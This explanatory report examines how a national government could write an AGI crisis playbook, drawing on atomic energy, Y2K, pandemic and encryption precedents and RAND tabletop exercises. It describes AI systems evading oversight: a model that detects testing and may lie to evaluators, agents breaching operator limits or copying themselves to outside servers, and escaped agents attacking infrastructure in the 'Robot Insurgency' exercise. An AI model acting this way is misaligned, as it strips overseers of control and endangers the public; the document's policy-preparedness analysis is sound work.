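# How a national government could respond to AGI: what an executive-branch playbook could contain

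## What is a playbook for AGI, and why might a government want one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Several of the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build it. A playbook for AGI is a plan that officials write before a crisis, setting out which events prompt which actions, who takes them and under what authority. Governments keep similar plans for epidemics, invasions and bank failures. The playbook would belong mainly to the executive branch, meaning the president or cabinet and their departments, because the executive can act within hours and a legislature usually cannot.

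Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, whose government has so far responded to AI one step at a time. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials examine new models before release. On September 29, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on safety controls and audits, an approach he described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Lawmakers had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in August, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). A playbook would address part of that criticism without requiring a new law.

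### The terms

Experts do not agree on what AGI means. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd of RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, use the term for human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. Oliver Stephenson's definition in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) is stricter, requiring skilled-human performance or better on the broad majority of economically valuable cognitive tasks, including AI research. OpenAI describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term".

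These differences matter to a planner because a plan that begins "when AGI arrives" would leave officials arguing over whether it had. A model that writes software better than almost any programmer but loses track of a month-long project might meet one definition and fail another. At a roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists held in the US Capitol in September 2025, several speakers preferred to define AGI by what it would do. One described it as the labour of millions of programmers, limited only by computing power. Another described a system that can "automate the process of automation" by speeding up AI research itself. A third, with governments in mind, talked of "deception machines" that would keep officials in a permanent fog of war.

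Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Stephenson wrote that no such system existed and that experts dispute whether one ever will. Official US documents may now also use the term for ordinary AI, such as a chatbot. Crowell & Moring reports that Trump, in an executive order of September 29, 2026, told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law permits.

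A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the US, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, is to test new models against a secret benchmark and decide which ones count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Companies train and run these models with compute, meaning chips and computing time. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the developer's consent or safeguards. This is one reason why *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats the theft of weights as a national emergency in itself.

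Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a matter of degree. US agencies have since defined a broader category, the "control incident", in guidance of October 16, 2026, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. A control incident occurs when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits their operator set. If an outsider uses hidden instructions to trick an agent into the same actions, the agencies count the agent as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. Unlike an ordinary cyberattack, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the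 AI system. An operator may end one in minutes, but it becomes loss of control if the operator cannot readily stop or correct the system.

### What separates a playbook from a strategy or a regulation

An executive branch can do much under existing laws. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, listed the main instruments in 2024: the terms of federal grants and contracts, the Defense Production Act (a 1950 law that lets the president direct and finance private production for national defense) and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers economic measures in a declared emergency. A president can also instruct his own departments. In the June 2026 order (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to put cyber defense first. Officials can also ask companies to cooperate voluntarily. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi,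 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commerce Department has reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with the companies' consent. A president cannot, however, spend money that Congress has not approved or impose a duty that no statute supports.

A strategy sets goals for the use of such powers. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration said the government should add AI to its existing incident response doctrine, and it gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a leading role (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). Officials know from this what to build, but a duty officer would still not know whom to call if a company reported one night that one of its models had copied itself to an outside server.

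Regulations bind companies. They apply whether or not anything has gone wrong, and usually take months or years to write. A playbook is a set of instructions for officials, who use the relevant part only when a trigger occurs, either an event or a measured capability. Wasil and colleagues recommended something close to this in 2024: formal plans for specific AI scenarios, "red-lines" or "triggers" to show when each plan starts, and regular drills to find where the plans fail.

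Journalists and lawyers use "playbook" more loosely. In Curi's headline, it refers to the programme of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has 120 days to advise the president. The "incident playbook" of October 2026 is voluntary advice to companies.

### Four events it might cover

A capability jump at home is a sudden advance by a domestic company. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading AI company announced a model equal to one million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent in the trade. Attackers and defenders in cyberspace might both have to start again. Wasil and colleagues imagine how a jump might look from inside the company. The firm's previous model made its research two to three times faster, and early estimates for the new one are ten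 times. The new model can recognise when it is being tested, and its evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. The company uses it anyway because it fears that a less careful rival will get there first. Some employees are alarmed but do not know which official to call. A playbook could solve that last problem by listing a telephone number. Deciding who checks the company's claims, and what officials may ask of the company in the meantime, would take more work.

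Officials learn of a jump in AI capability abroad through intelligence, often second-hand, and cannot send an inspector to check. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that begins with US intelligence reporting that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A real advance might be less dramatic. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable observed that China's "AI Plus" policy gives more weight to spreading AI through manufacturing and health care than to a single breakthrough, and that "good enough" systems in wide use could bring large strategic gains. A trigger based only on record-breaking Chinese models would miss such a shift. The speakers also distinguished escalation over AI, in which states take destabilising steps to get ahead or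 hold a rival back, from escalation through AI, in which automated cyber or military systems lead someone to misjudge. A hasty response to a foreign advance could start an escalation over AI.

An AI incident already under way leaves the least time to respond. It could be a control incident, a foreign state's theft of a powerful model's weights or, in another scenario from Wasil and colleagues, the discovery that users have bypassed a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Each emergency requires different people. A control incident calls first for the company's own engineers, who can shut agents down and preserve the evidence. A stolen model involves intelligence agencies from the start, and a biological threat brings in health officials who may never have dealt with an AI company. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and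 colleagues (2025) report that players in a RAND exercise on attacks by AI systems wanted a detailed response plan in place before the crisis began.

A rapid economic shock would be a fall in employment or wages too fast for ordinary unemployment insurance to absorb. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota on a workshop co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office, suggests that governments address fears of job loss with retraining and income support. To make this a playbook entry, officials would have to choose the level of unemployment that triggers payments, decide who qualifies, and find the money. In the United States, much of this would require Congress to act, so a draft bill may be more useful preparation than a draft executive order.

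### Why plan for something so uncertain?

AI systems have become too capable for some of the tests used to measure them. METR, a nonprofit, tracks how long a coding task AI can complete by itself, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes its benchmark as saturated. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours of skilled human work. By October, US agencies were telling companies to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to the National Law Review article. None of this is proof of AGI, and forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think AGI and superintelligence could be as little as one or two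 years away. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, said in December 2024 that AGI was perhaps 10 or 20 years away, and some of the forecasts Stephenson surveyed extend to later this century and beyond.

RAND researchers Chorev and Predd (2025) treat this uncertainty as a reason to plan. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, they start from the point that national security leaders have little control over their own agenda. The attacks of September 11 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for where they might lead. Chorev and Predd expect AI to cause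 greater disruption, perhaps within this presidential term, and want leaders to prepare whether they are bullish or bearish about the technology.

*You Yes You Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, an essay addressed to AI policy organisations, argues that preparation has to come first because people handling a crisis have no time to think and use ideas they already have. In 2008 Ben Bernanke, the head of the US central bank, drew on his academic study of the Great Depression. After September 11, officials turned old reports on intelligence reform into law, but they also picked a familiar enemy, Iraq, which the essay counts as a bad result. Iraq is a warning to anyone who writes a playbook, because officials in a crisis will choose a poor plan that is ready over a good one that still has to be written. The essay recommends a detailed list of tasks for the one to three most likely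 crises, updated twice a year. It concedes that anyone who acts on the list too early makes it harder for everyone else to win support.

All this supports having plans, but it does not yet show that plans matter more than early rules. That conclusion also assumes that rules written now would fit the wrong technology. Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, holds that view. He told Curi that the worst course would be to regulate on "a static set of knowledge" and meet the unintended consequences later. He has a point about rules that name particular capabilities or amounts of compute, since those date quickly, but his argument is weaker against rules that only give officials information. Officials can't respond to a trigger if they don't know it has been met, and under a voluntary scheme they learn what companies choose to show them. Wasil and colleagues want auditors stationed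 inside AI companies and regular interviews with their staff. Companies may agree to both, but if they refuse, the plan depends on a legal duty already being in place.

The Federation of American Scientists records that some sceptics consider AGI too distant or too incoherent a concept to deserve policymakers' sustained attention. Others, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, regard AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, which will change society slowly and leave time to adjust. Some expect diminishing returns from larger models. If the sceptics are right, a cabinet that rehearses for AGI wastes scarce attention and may adopt emergency measures it does not need. The history of the field gives them some support, since participants in the roundtable themselves noted that forecasts of AGI have been unreliable.

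The usual reply is that many preparations are useful either way. The roundtable's participants called these "no-regrets" actions, such as hiring people who can test a model independently, giving companies a secure channel for reporting incidents, and rehearsing the response. A government can also plan without defining AGI by tying its triggers to something observable, such as a system that automates a large part of AI research or works for long periods without supervision. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, acknowledges that nobody knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible, but still wants precautions against the worst outcomes. The agreement at the roundtable is somewhat weaker evidence because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, co-hosted and paid for the event, though the argument doesn't depend on who took part.

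This reply is strongest for incidents. A stolen model or an agent that breaks out of its test environment can do harm even if it isn't AGI, and the guidance of October 2026 shows that US agencies no longer see runaway agents as a distant problem. For a capability jump, the reply supports fewer measures. Better testing and a contact list would waste little money or effort if the jump never came, but halting development, taking over a company or confronting China would be a very serious mistake if the government had acted on one company's exaggerated claim. Officials can still prepare for such decisions with little effort by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify them.

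## What do earlier technologies teach about such planning?

Governments have had to make similar decisions before about technologies whose development they could not predict. In the 1940s the United States built an atomic bomb in secret and then tried to place the technology under international control. In the 1990s it tried to keep strong encryption software from spreading abroad and led a national effort to fix the Y2K computer bug before 2000. American and British officials also wrote pandemic plans years before Covid-19.

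### Atomic energy, 1942 to 1946

President Roosevelt wanted an atomic bomb before Germany had one. In 1942 he put the US Army in charge of the work, which became known as the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $2 billion, and at its peak it employed about 125,000 people, few of whom knew what they were making. The government owned the plants and paid companies such as DuPont to build and run them. Only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for.

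Officials gave much less thought to what would follow. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, did not set up a committee on postwar policy until May 1945, about ten weeks before the first test. The War Department then drafted a bill that would have given military officers a large role. Scientists from the project campaigned against it, and Congress chose civilian control instead. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946, gave a commission of five civilians ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly every plant that made it. Private firms could take part only on the commission's terms.

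The Act also made secrecy the default for information about atomic energy. Government information is normally open until an official classifies it, but everything about the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power was "restricted data" until the commission decided to release it. The heaviest penalty for passing it on was death. Lawyers later called such information "born secret", because on a literal reading the rule covers even a weapon design that a private physicist works out from published science.

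The United States was the only country with the bomb for about four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought the Soviet Union might need as many as 20 years to build one, but it tested its first in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence the main features of the design before the Act existed. The secrecy rules ended cooperation with Britain, a partner in the wartime project, and British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. Secrecy failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, the state American officials feared most, though it may have slowed other countries by an amount nobody can measure.

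The plan for international control was more original. In January 1946 James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Acheson (1946) described its task as studying the "controls and safeguards" needed to protect the US government. The members lacked the time and skills to do this, according to an introduction to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, so Acheson turned to outside consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led them, and the others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three men from industry. They wrote the report, which is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

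The consultants saw no security in a treaty that banned atomic weapons and relied on inspection and other "police-like methods" (quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*). A country needs the same mines and much of the same machinery for atomic power as for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that many proposals of the time began from this dual nature. An inspector at a legal plant would have to prove that its owners meant to misuse it. The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous stages out of national hands. An international Atomic Development Authority would be the sole owner of the technology, according to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*. A country that then opened its own uranium mine would be in violation, whatever its intentions.

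They also wanted the authority itself to do research. According to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. The original had relied on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. Baruch's version would punish violators swiftly, deny permanent members of the Security Council a veto over the punishment, and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. He presented it on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterward. Ten members of the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining,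 but it went no further.

The plan might have failed even without Baruch's amendments, which his critics blame. When foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet side placed atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Stalin already had a bomb programme, and under either version of the plan he would have had to stop it while the Americans still held their bombs. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks.

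In 1946 the American government knew exactly what it had built, because it owned the plants and paid nearly all the experts. Today's government lacks that knowledge of AI because companies hold the expertise and own the machines, so a Manhattan Project for AI would require a takeover or a very large contract before any research began. A thief can also copy model weights in hours and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. The consultants' method of sorting safe activities from dangerous ones would also be hard to apply to a model that can use the same training to design a medicine or a poison. Chips are more like uranium, since few factories can make the most advanced ones.

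### The Year 2000 fault

For decades programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1966 became 66. In 2000 a computer might read 00 as 1900 and then miscalculate a pension, reject a payment or shut down. People particularly feared that many systems, including electricity, banking and telephones, would fail on the same night.

The US government was late to start preparing its computers for the year 2000. In May 1997 only 21 per cent of the critical systems at 24 major federal departments and agencies could handle the date change, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by GAO, Congress's auditor. That November Senator Robert Bennett wrote to President Clinton suggesting that he appoint a "czar", the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem later recounted. In February 1998 Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000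 Conversion by executive order, with the goal that no critical federal system would be disrupted. He chose John Koskinen, a former senior budget official, to run it.

Koskinen described his methods in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020). He told cabinet secretaries that they could send anyone to the council who could make decisions on the spot. He also persuaded independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve to join, although they usually keep their distance from the White House. In one afternoon the members listed 25 areas outside the federal government where failures would hurt the country, from power stations to drug companies. For each area, Koskinen asked the national trade association to form a working group with a federal agency. Many associations protested that they wrote policy papers and lobbied but had never organised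 operations.

Company lawyers were a bigger obstacle. They told firms not to discuss the fault with competitors, because doing so might breach antitrust law and a firm might be sued if its information proved wrong. Koskinen asked Congress for a law limiting this liability, and told members that if they could do only one thing about the problem, it should be this. The law took effect in October 1998, and he credits it with freeing the flow of information. But in its first report, in February 1999, the Senate committee found companies still reluctant to admit poor progress, despite a securities rule that required disclosure. Companies most often cited fear of lawsuits and of losing a competitive advantage.

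Koskinen also had to keep the public calm without hiding anything. From January 1999 he had the working groups publish progress reports every quarter. Oil and gas companies worried that admitting they were 40 per cent finished would cause a panic. He told them that if they were candid about the delay, the public would trust them when they later claimed success. He attended 23 local meetings at which utilities, banks and emergency managers answered questions. In KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024), the historian Zachary Loeb recalls residents forming groups that stocked food banks and planned to check on their neighbours.

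For the night itself, the council opened a coordination centre with 175 to 200 staff. They presumed every sector was "green" and would change it to "yellow" or "red" if a serious incident occurred, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The centre could not make decisions, but many of the officials who could were in the building.

By December 1999, the share of critical federal systems that could handle the year 2000 date change had risen to 99.9 per cent. Some faults still occurred, but none caused serious disruption. The Defense Department could not process data from one satellite intelligence system, so it used other procedures and had the system fully working again on January 3. Equipment that warns pilots of dangerous low-level winds failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have affected flights in bad weather.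 The United States had spent about $100 billion on preparations, including about $8.5 billion in federal money.

People still disagree about whether the money spent on Y2K averted a disaster. The Australian economist Quiggin (2005) argued in *The Y2K scare* that most of it was wasted, and that for all but a few critical systems it would have been cheaper to "fix on failure", meaning to wait and repair whatever broke. His best evidence is Italy, where the official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999 and little went wrong. Small firms and schools that had done nothing also reopened in January with few problems. He notes that neither Australia nor the United States compared costs with benefits afterwards. He thinks governments overspent because an official who argued for spending less could expect modest credit if he was right and heavy blame if he was wrong, while one who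 spent too much could always say that the spending had worked.

Koskinen answered early in 2000, in an interview with the State Department's Office of International Information Programs (2000), that less-prepared countries depended less on digital technology and had used lessons learned by others. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software makers sent their repairs around the world, which protected even people who had done nothing. Quiggin replies that Italy had plenty of computers, and asks why Australia did not simply copy the Italians. One answer is that somebody had to pay for the first repairs before other countries could copy them for free.

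Test results are better evidence than the quiet night, since they show what would have failed without repairs. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) collects several. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one car plant forward to December 31, 1999, and the security system locked everyone in or out. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers, found that 83 of them used dates, and found faults in about three of those. The Kraft figures partly support both sides. More than 99 per cent of the controllers would have worked without repairs, as Quiggin would expect. But Kraft had to stop a production line if its controller gave errors, and it could not know which controllers were faulty without testing them.

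Thomas had led a large consulting firm's year-2000 work, so he had a stake in the question, as did Koskinen. Even so, the case for repairing large record systems is strong. Social Security alone had more than 50 million lines of code to check. The case for inspecting every lift and vending machine is much weaker. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips embedded in equipment to fail, but a year later, after more testing, they expected 0.001 per cent. Testing a sample earlier might have saved much of the money.

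Y2K was easier for governments to prepare for than AGI is. Everyone knew the deadline, engineers understood the fault, and a firm could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. No foreign power wanted the repairs to fail. Companies also had good commercial reasons to fix their own systems, while an AI company may lose business if it delays a model or reports a weakness.

### Pandemics

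Planning for a pandemic resembles planning for AGI more closely, because neither the date nor the germ is known in advance. In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, finished a *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats and Biological Incidents*. Its 69 pages set out, stage by stage, the questions officials should ask, the decisions that follow and the agencies responsible. It lists new coronaviruses among the possible threats. One of its early questions is whether health workers have enough protective equipment and, if not, whether to release some from the national stockpile.

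A new administration took office in January 2017. In 2018 its national security adviser, John Bolton, merged the council's directorate for global health security into another one. When *Politico* published the playbook in March 2020, an official said that it was dated and that later plans had superseded it. Later plans did exist. In May 2020 Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that the previous administration had left no plan, but he had to withdraw the claim within days. Federal agencies had waited until mid-March to place bulk orders for medical-grade masks, according to an Associated Press review of contracts. Nobody can show that the playbook would have changed this. It included the right question for officials to ask, but the unit with the most reason to ask it had already been merged into another directorate.

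Before Covid-19, Britain had planned for the wrong disease. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), pandemic influenza was at the top of the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and officials did not prepare for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, under the former judge Heather Hallett, found broader faults in its first report, published in July 2024. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It focused on coping with the effects of an outbreak and gave too little attention to preventing its spread, or to what the response would do to the economy and society. Ministers largely abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived, and then had to improvise measures such as lockdowns and mass testing.

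Hallett attributed this partly to the choice of disease to plan for, but also to an overly complex set of responsible bodies, advisers who did not challenge one another enough, and a habit of planning around a single worst case. She recommended an independent statutory body for civil emergencies and a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years.

American planners have had a similar bias. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios behind one federal list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, and they favour planning around abilities a government needs in many different crises, such as tracing a threat or reaching the right company quickly. This is sensible, though some responses can't be prepared until the specific threat is known. The ability to trace infections would have helped in 2020 whatever the virus, but a vaccine has to match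 the disease, so nobody could have stockpiled one for Covid-19.

The US government solved the vaccine problem with money. Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration announced in May 2020, was a joint programme of the health and defense departments. Its goal was 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. Companies normally finish their trials before they build factories, because most vaccine candidates fail. Under Warp Speed they did both at once and the government took on much of the financial risk. Officials spread the bets over six candidates that used three different technologies:

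| Company | Initial purchase or supply agreement in 2020 | Doses | What followed in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | 100 million | Emergency authorisation, December 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.5 billion, besides earlier development funds | 100 million | Emergency authorisation, December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | About $1 billion | 100 million | Emergency authorisation, February 2021 |
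| Novavax | $1.6 billion | 100 million | Emergency authorisation, July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2 billion | 300 million | None |
| Sanofi and GSK | Up to $2.1 billion | 100 million | None |

Pfizer paid for its own development and would receive the government's money only if regulators authorised its vaccine and it delivered the doses, so the contract removed the risk of having no buyer but left the scientific risk with the company. By contrast, the government paid for much of Moderna's research and trials. The first Americans outside a trial received a vaccine in mid-December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But by the end of January 2021 the companies had released about 64 million doses, far below the original goal.

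Two of the six candidates never reached American patients. The plan allowed for this because officials did not know which candidates would succeed, and a few billion dollars was small compared with the cost of another month of the pandemic.

Operation Warp Speed is a poor guide to building AGI, since AI companies already have investors willing to pay for speed. It fits better where the market supplies too little, such as defensive software that hospitals need but cannot afford. Even there, success would be harder to judge than it was in 2020, when each vaccine passed or failed a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers, under rules that regulators had refined over decades. No comparable trial exists for the claim that an AI system is under control, so a contract that pays on success would first need an agreed definition of success.

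### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, the US government treated it as a weapon and required a licence to export it. By the early 1990s, companies could easily get permission only for products with short keys, usually of 40 bits. The government limited key length so that the NSA could keep reading foreign communications. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 65,000 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

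In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a different plan for use at home, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong method designed by the NSA. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority to tap a line could obtain both halves and listen. Nobody had to buy the chip, but officials hoped that the government's own orders would make it cheap and popular enough to become the standard without a law.

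Hardly anyone outside government wanted the Clipper chip. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose encryption keys the US government held, and American customers could find alternatives without that drawback. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the system did not even guarantee access for the police. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip, and the receiving chip checked the block against a code of only 16 bits. A user could use trial and error to find a false block that passed the check, and then make calls the police could not decode. The project had effectively ended by 1996.

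The export controls lasted longer but had the same weakness. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally send overseas, while a disk with the same text needed a licence. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended relaxing the controls step by step. It judged that wider use of encryption would on balance help the country, including its police, by protecting businesses from theft.

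Clinton partly relaxed the controls that November. In Executive Order 13026 he transferred most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, and companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a system for recovering keys. He also tried to answer the free-speech objection by stating that the government controlled encryption software because of what it could do, not because of any information it contained. In 1999 a federal appeals panel nevertheless ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his source code, but the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

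By then the evidence suggested that the controls were not working. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The next year, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American firms were losing sales to foreign ones, and the controls did little to keep strong encryption from anyone with an internet connection. In January 2000 the administration allowed companies to export mass-market encryption with keys of any length after a single review. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak, export-grade keys from the old policy, and that an attacker could force a modern browser to use them.

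An openly published model resembles PGP, because no government can recall it once people have copied it. Controls on the most capable unpublished models have a better chance than controls on PGP ever had. A good programmer can write an encryption program in a few weeks, but training a frontier model takes vast amounts of compute, and its developer can keep the weights on its own servers. These controls weaken if foreign rivals release something nearly as good, just as the 805 foreign products undermined the American rules.

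### Where the lessons agree and where they conflict

In three of the cases, the person or unit responsible mattered more than the document. Koskinen had no detailed playbook when he began, but he had the president's backing and an official in every department who could make decisions. The 2016 pandemic playbook was detailed, but four years later its intended users had left or had never read it. The British strategy had too many owners. Wasil and colleagues cite the White House pandemic office, which Congress created after Covid-19 to keep plans current and the president informed, as an example of preparedness. An AI playbook, however good, will need someone whose job continues after an election, or at least someone who has to brief a successor.

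Governments also did badly when they planned around one picture of the future. Groves expected the Soviet Union to take up to 20 years to build an atomic bomb, British officials expected the next pandemic to be influenza, and the designers of the Clipper encryption chip expected people to buy it. Warp Speed is the exception, because its managers assumed that some of their bets would fail. Testing a plan's assumptions can correct it and costs much less than running six parallel programmes. Blaze found the flaw in Clipper with a single prototype, and wider testing of embedded chips showed in 1999 that fears of year-2000 failures in them had been exaggerated more than a thousandfold.

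The precedents differ on secrecy. Koskinen needed competitors to share their faults, and got Congress to protect them when they did. Under the Atomic Energy Act, people who shared what they knew risked prison or even the death penalty. Sharing made sense for date faults because a repair helps everyone who receives it, and secrecy made sense for bomb designs because they help an enemy. AI involves both kinds of information, sometimes in the same report. If a company finds that its model can break out of a common type of test environment, other companies need to know quickly, but the exact method would also help an attacker. A rule set in advance that all AI information must be shared, or that all of it must be kept secret, would get many such cases wrong.

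They conflict on timing as well. Quiggin's "fix on failure" policy would have been reasonable for most office computers in 2000 but terrible for a virus whose cases doubled every few days. It depends on a failure staying small long enough for someone to repair it. A faulty AI product in one company's billing department probably would, but stolen model weights or an agent that copies itself to new servers would not. The case for spending money in advance is therefore much stronger for those threats than for AI in general.

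Finally, purchasing power worked for vaccines because Pfizer, the government and patients all wanted a vaccine that worked. It failed for Clipper, where the government was paying for a feature that its citizens regarded as a defect. AI companies would probably welcome public money for better security against theft, since that protects their own investment. They have less reason to want a device that lets officials switch their models off, so a government that wants one should not expect to get it by placing orders.

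## What have crisis exercises found that officials would lack?

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants play officials facing an invented crisis. It can test a plan cheaply, or show what a plan would need before anyone writes one. By October 2025, RAND had held 52 sessions on AGI, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time, according to Girven, a RAND researcher. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

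### How RAND runs an exercise

Each session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting of the National Security Council that prepares recommendations for the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The fictional crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that politics and technology have otherwise changed little.

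In the first of two turns, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information. Participants discuss what the events mean, consider courses of action and recommend one. In the second turn, the crisis worsens or changes unexpectedly, and participants then revisit their first recommendation. Some groups also work backward from the disaster to ask what could have prevented it. The format predates the current interest in AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes its use with security officials and telecommunications companies in an imaginary conflict.

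A notetaker records each discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and list the judgments that decisions depended on, as well as the capabilities and prewritten playbooks participants wished they had.

### An attack by an unknown enemy

The exercise "Robot Insurgency", which Smith and colleagues ran four times starting in spring 2025, begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country. Reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world, and the government does not know who is responsible.

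Participants found that nearly everything depended on who or what was behind the attack. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, and wanted to act first in places where China might move next, such as the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped its operators, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. The United States could hardly get that help while rushing forces to the Taiwan Strait, so wrongly blaming China could antagonise the government whose help it needed most.

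Participants listed several "no-regret" responses, which made sense whoever was responsible and could start while investigators were still working. They included stronger cyber defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications, the isolation of data centres that the attacker might have entered, and plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The term "no-regret" slightly understates the harm these measures could do, since isolating a data centre also cuts off its innocent customers. Participants said they could not estimate the economic and social side effects of the emergency measures they favoured.

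In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and taking control of factories, and they do not communicate with anyone. All four groups wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread so far, so they put more weight on preparing beforehand.

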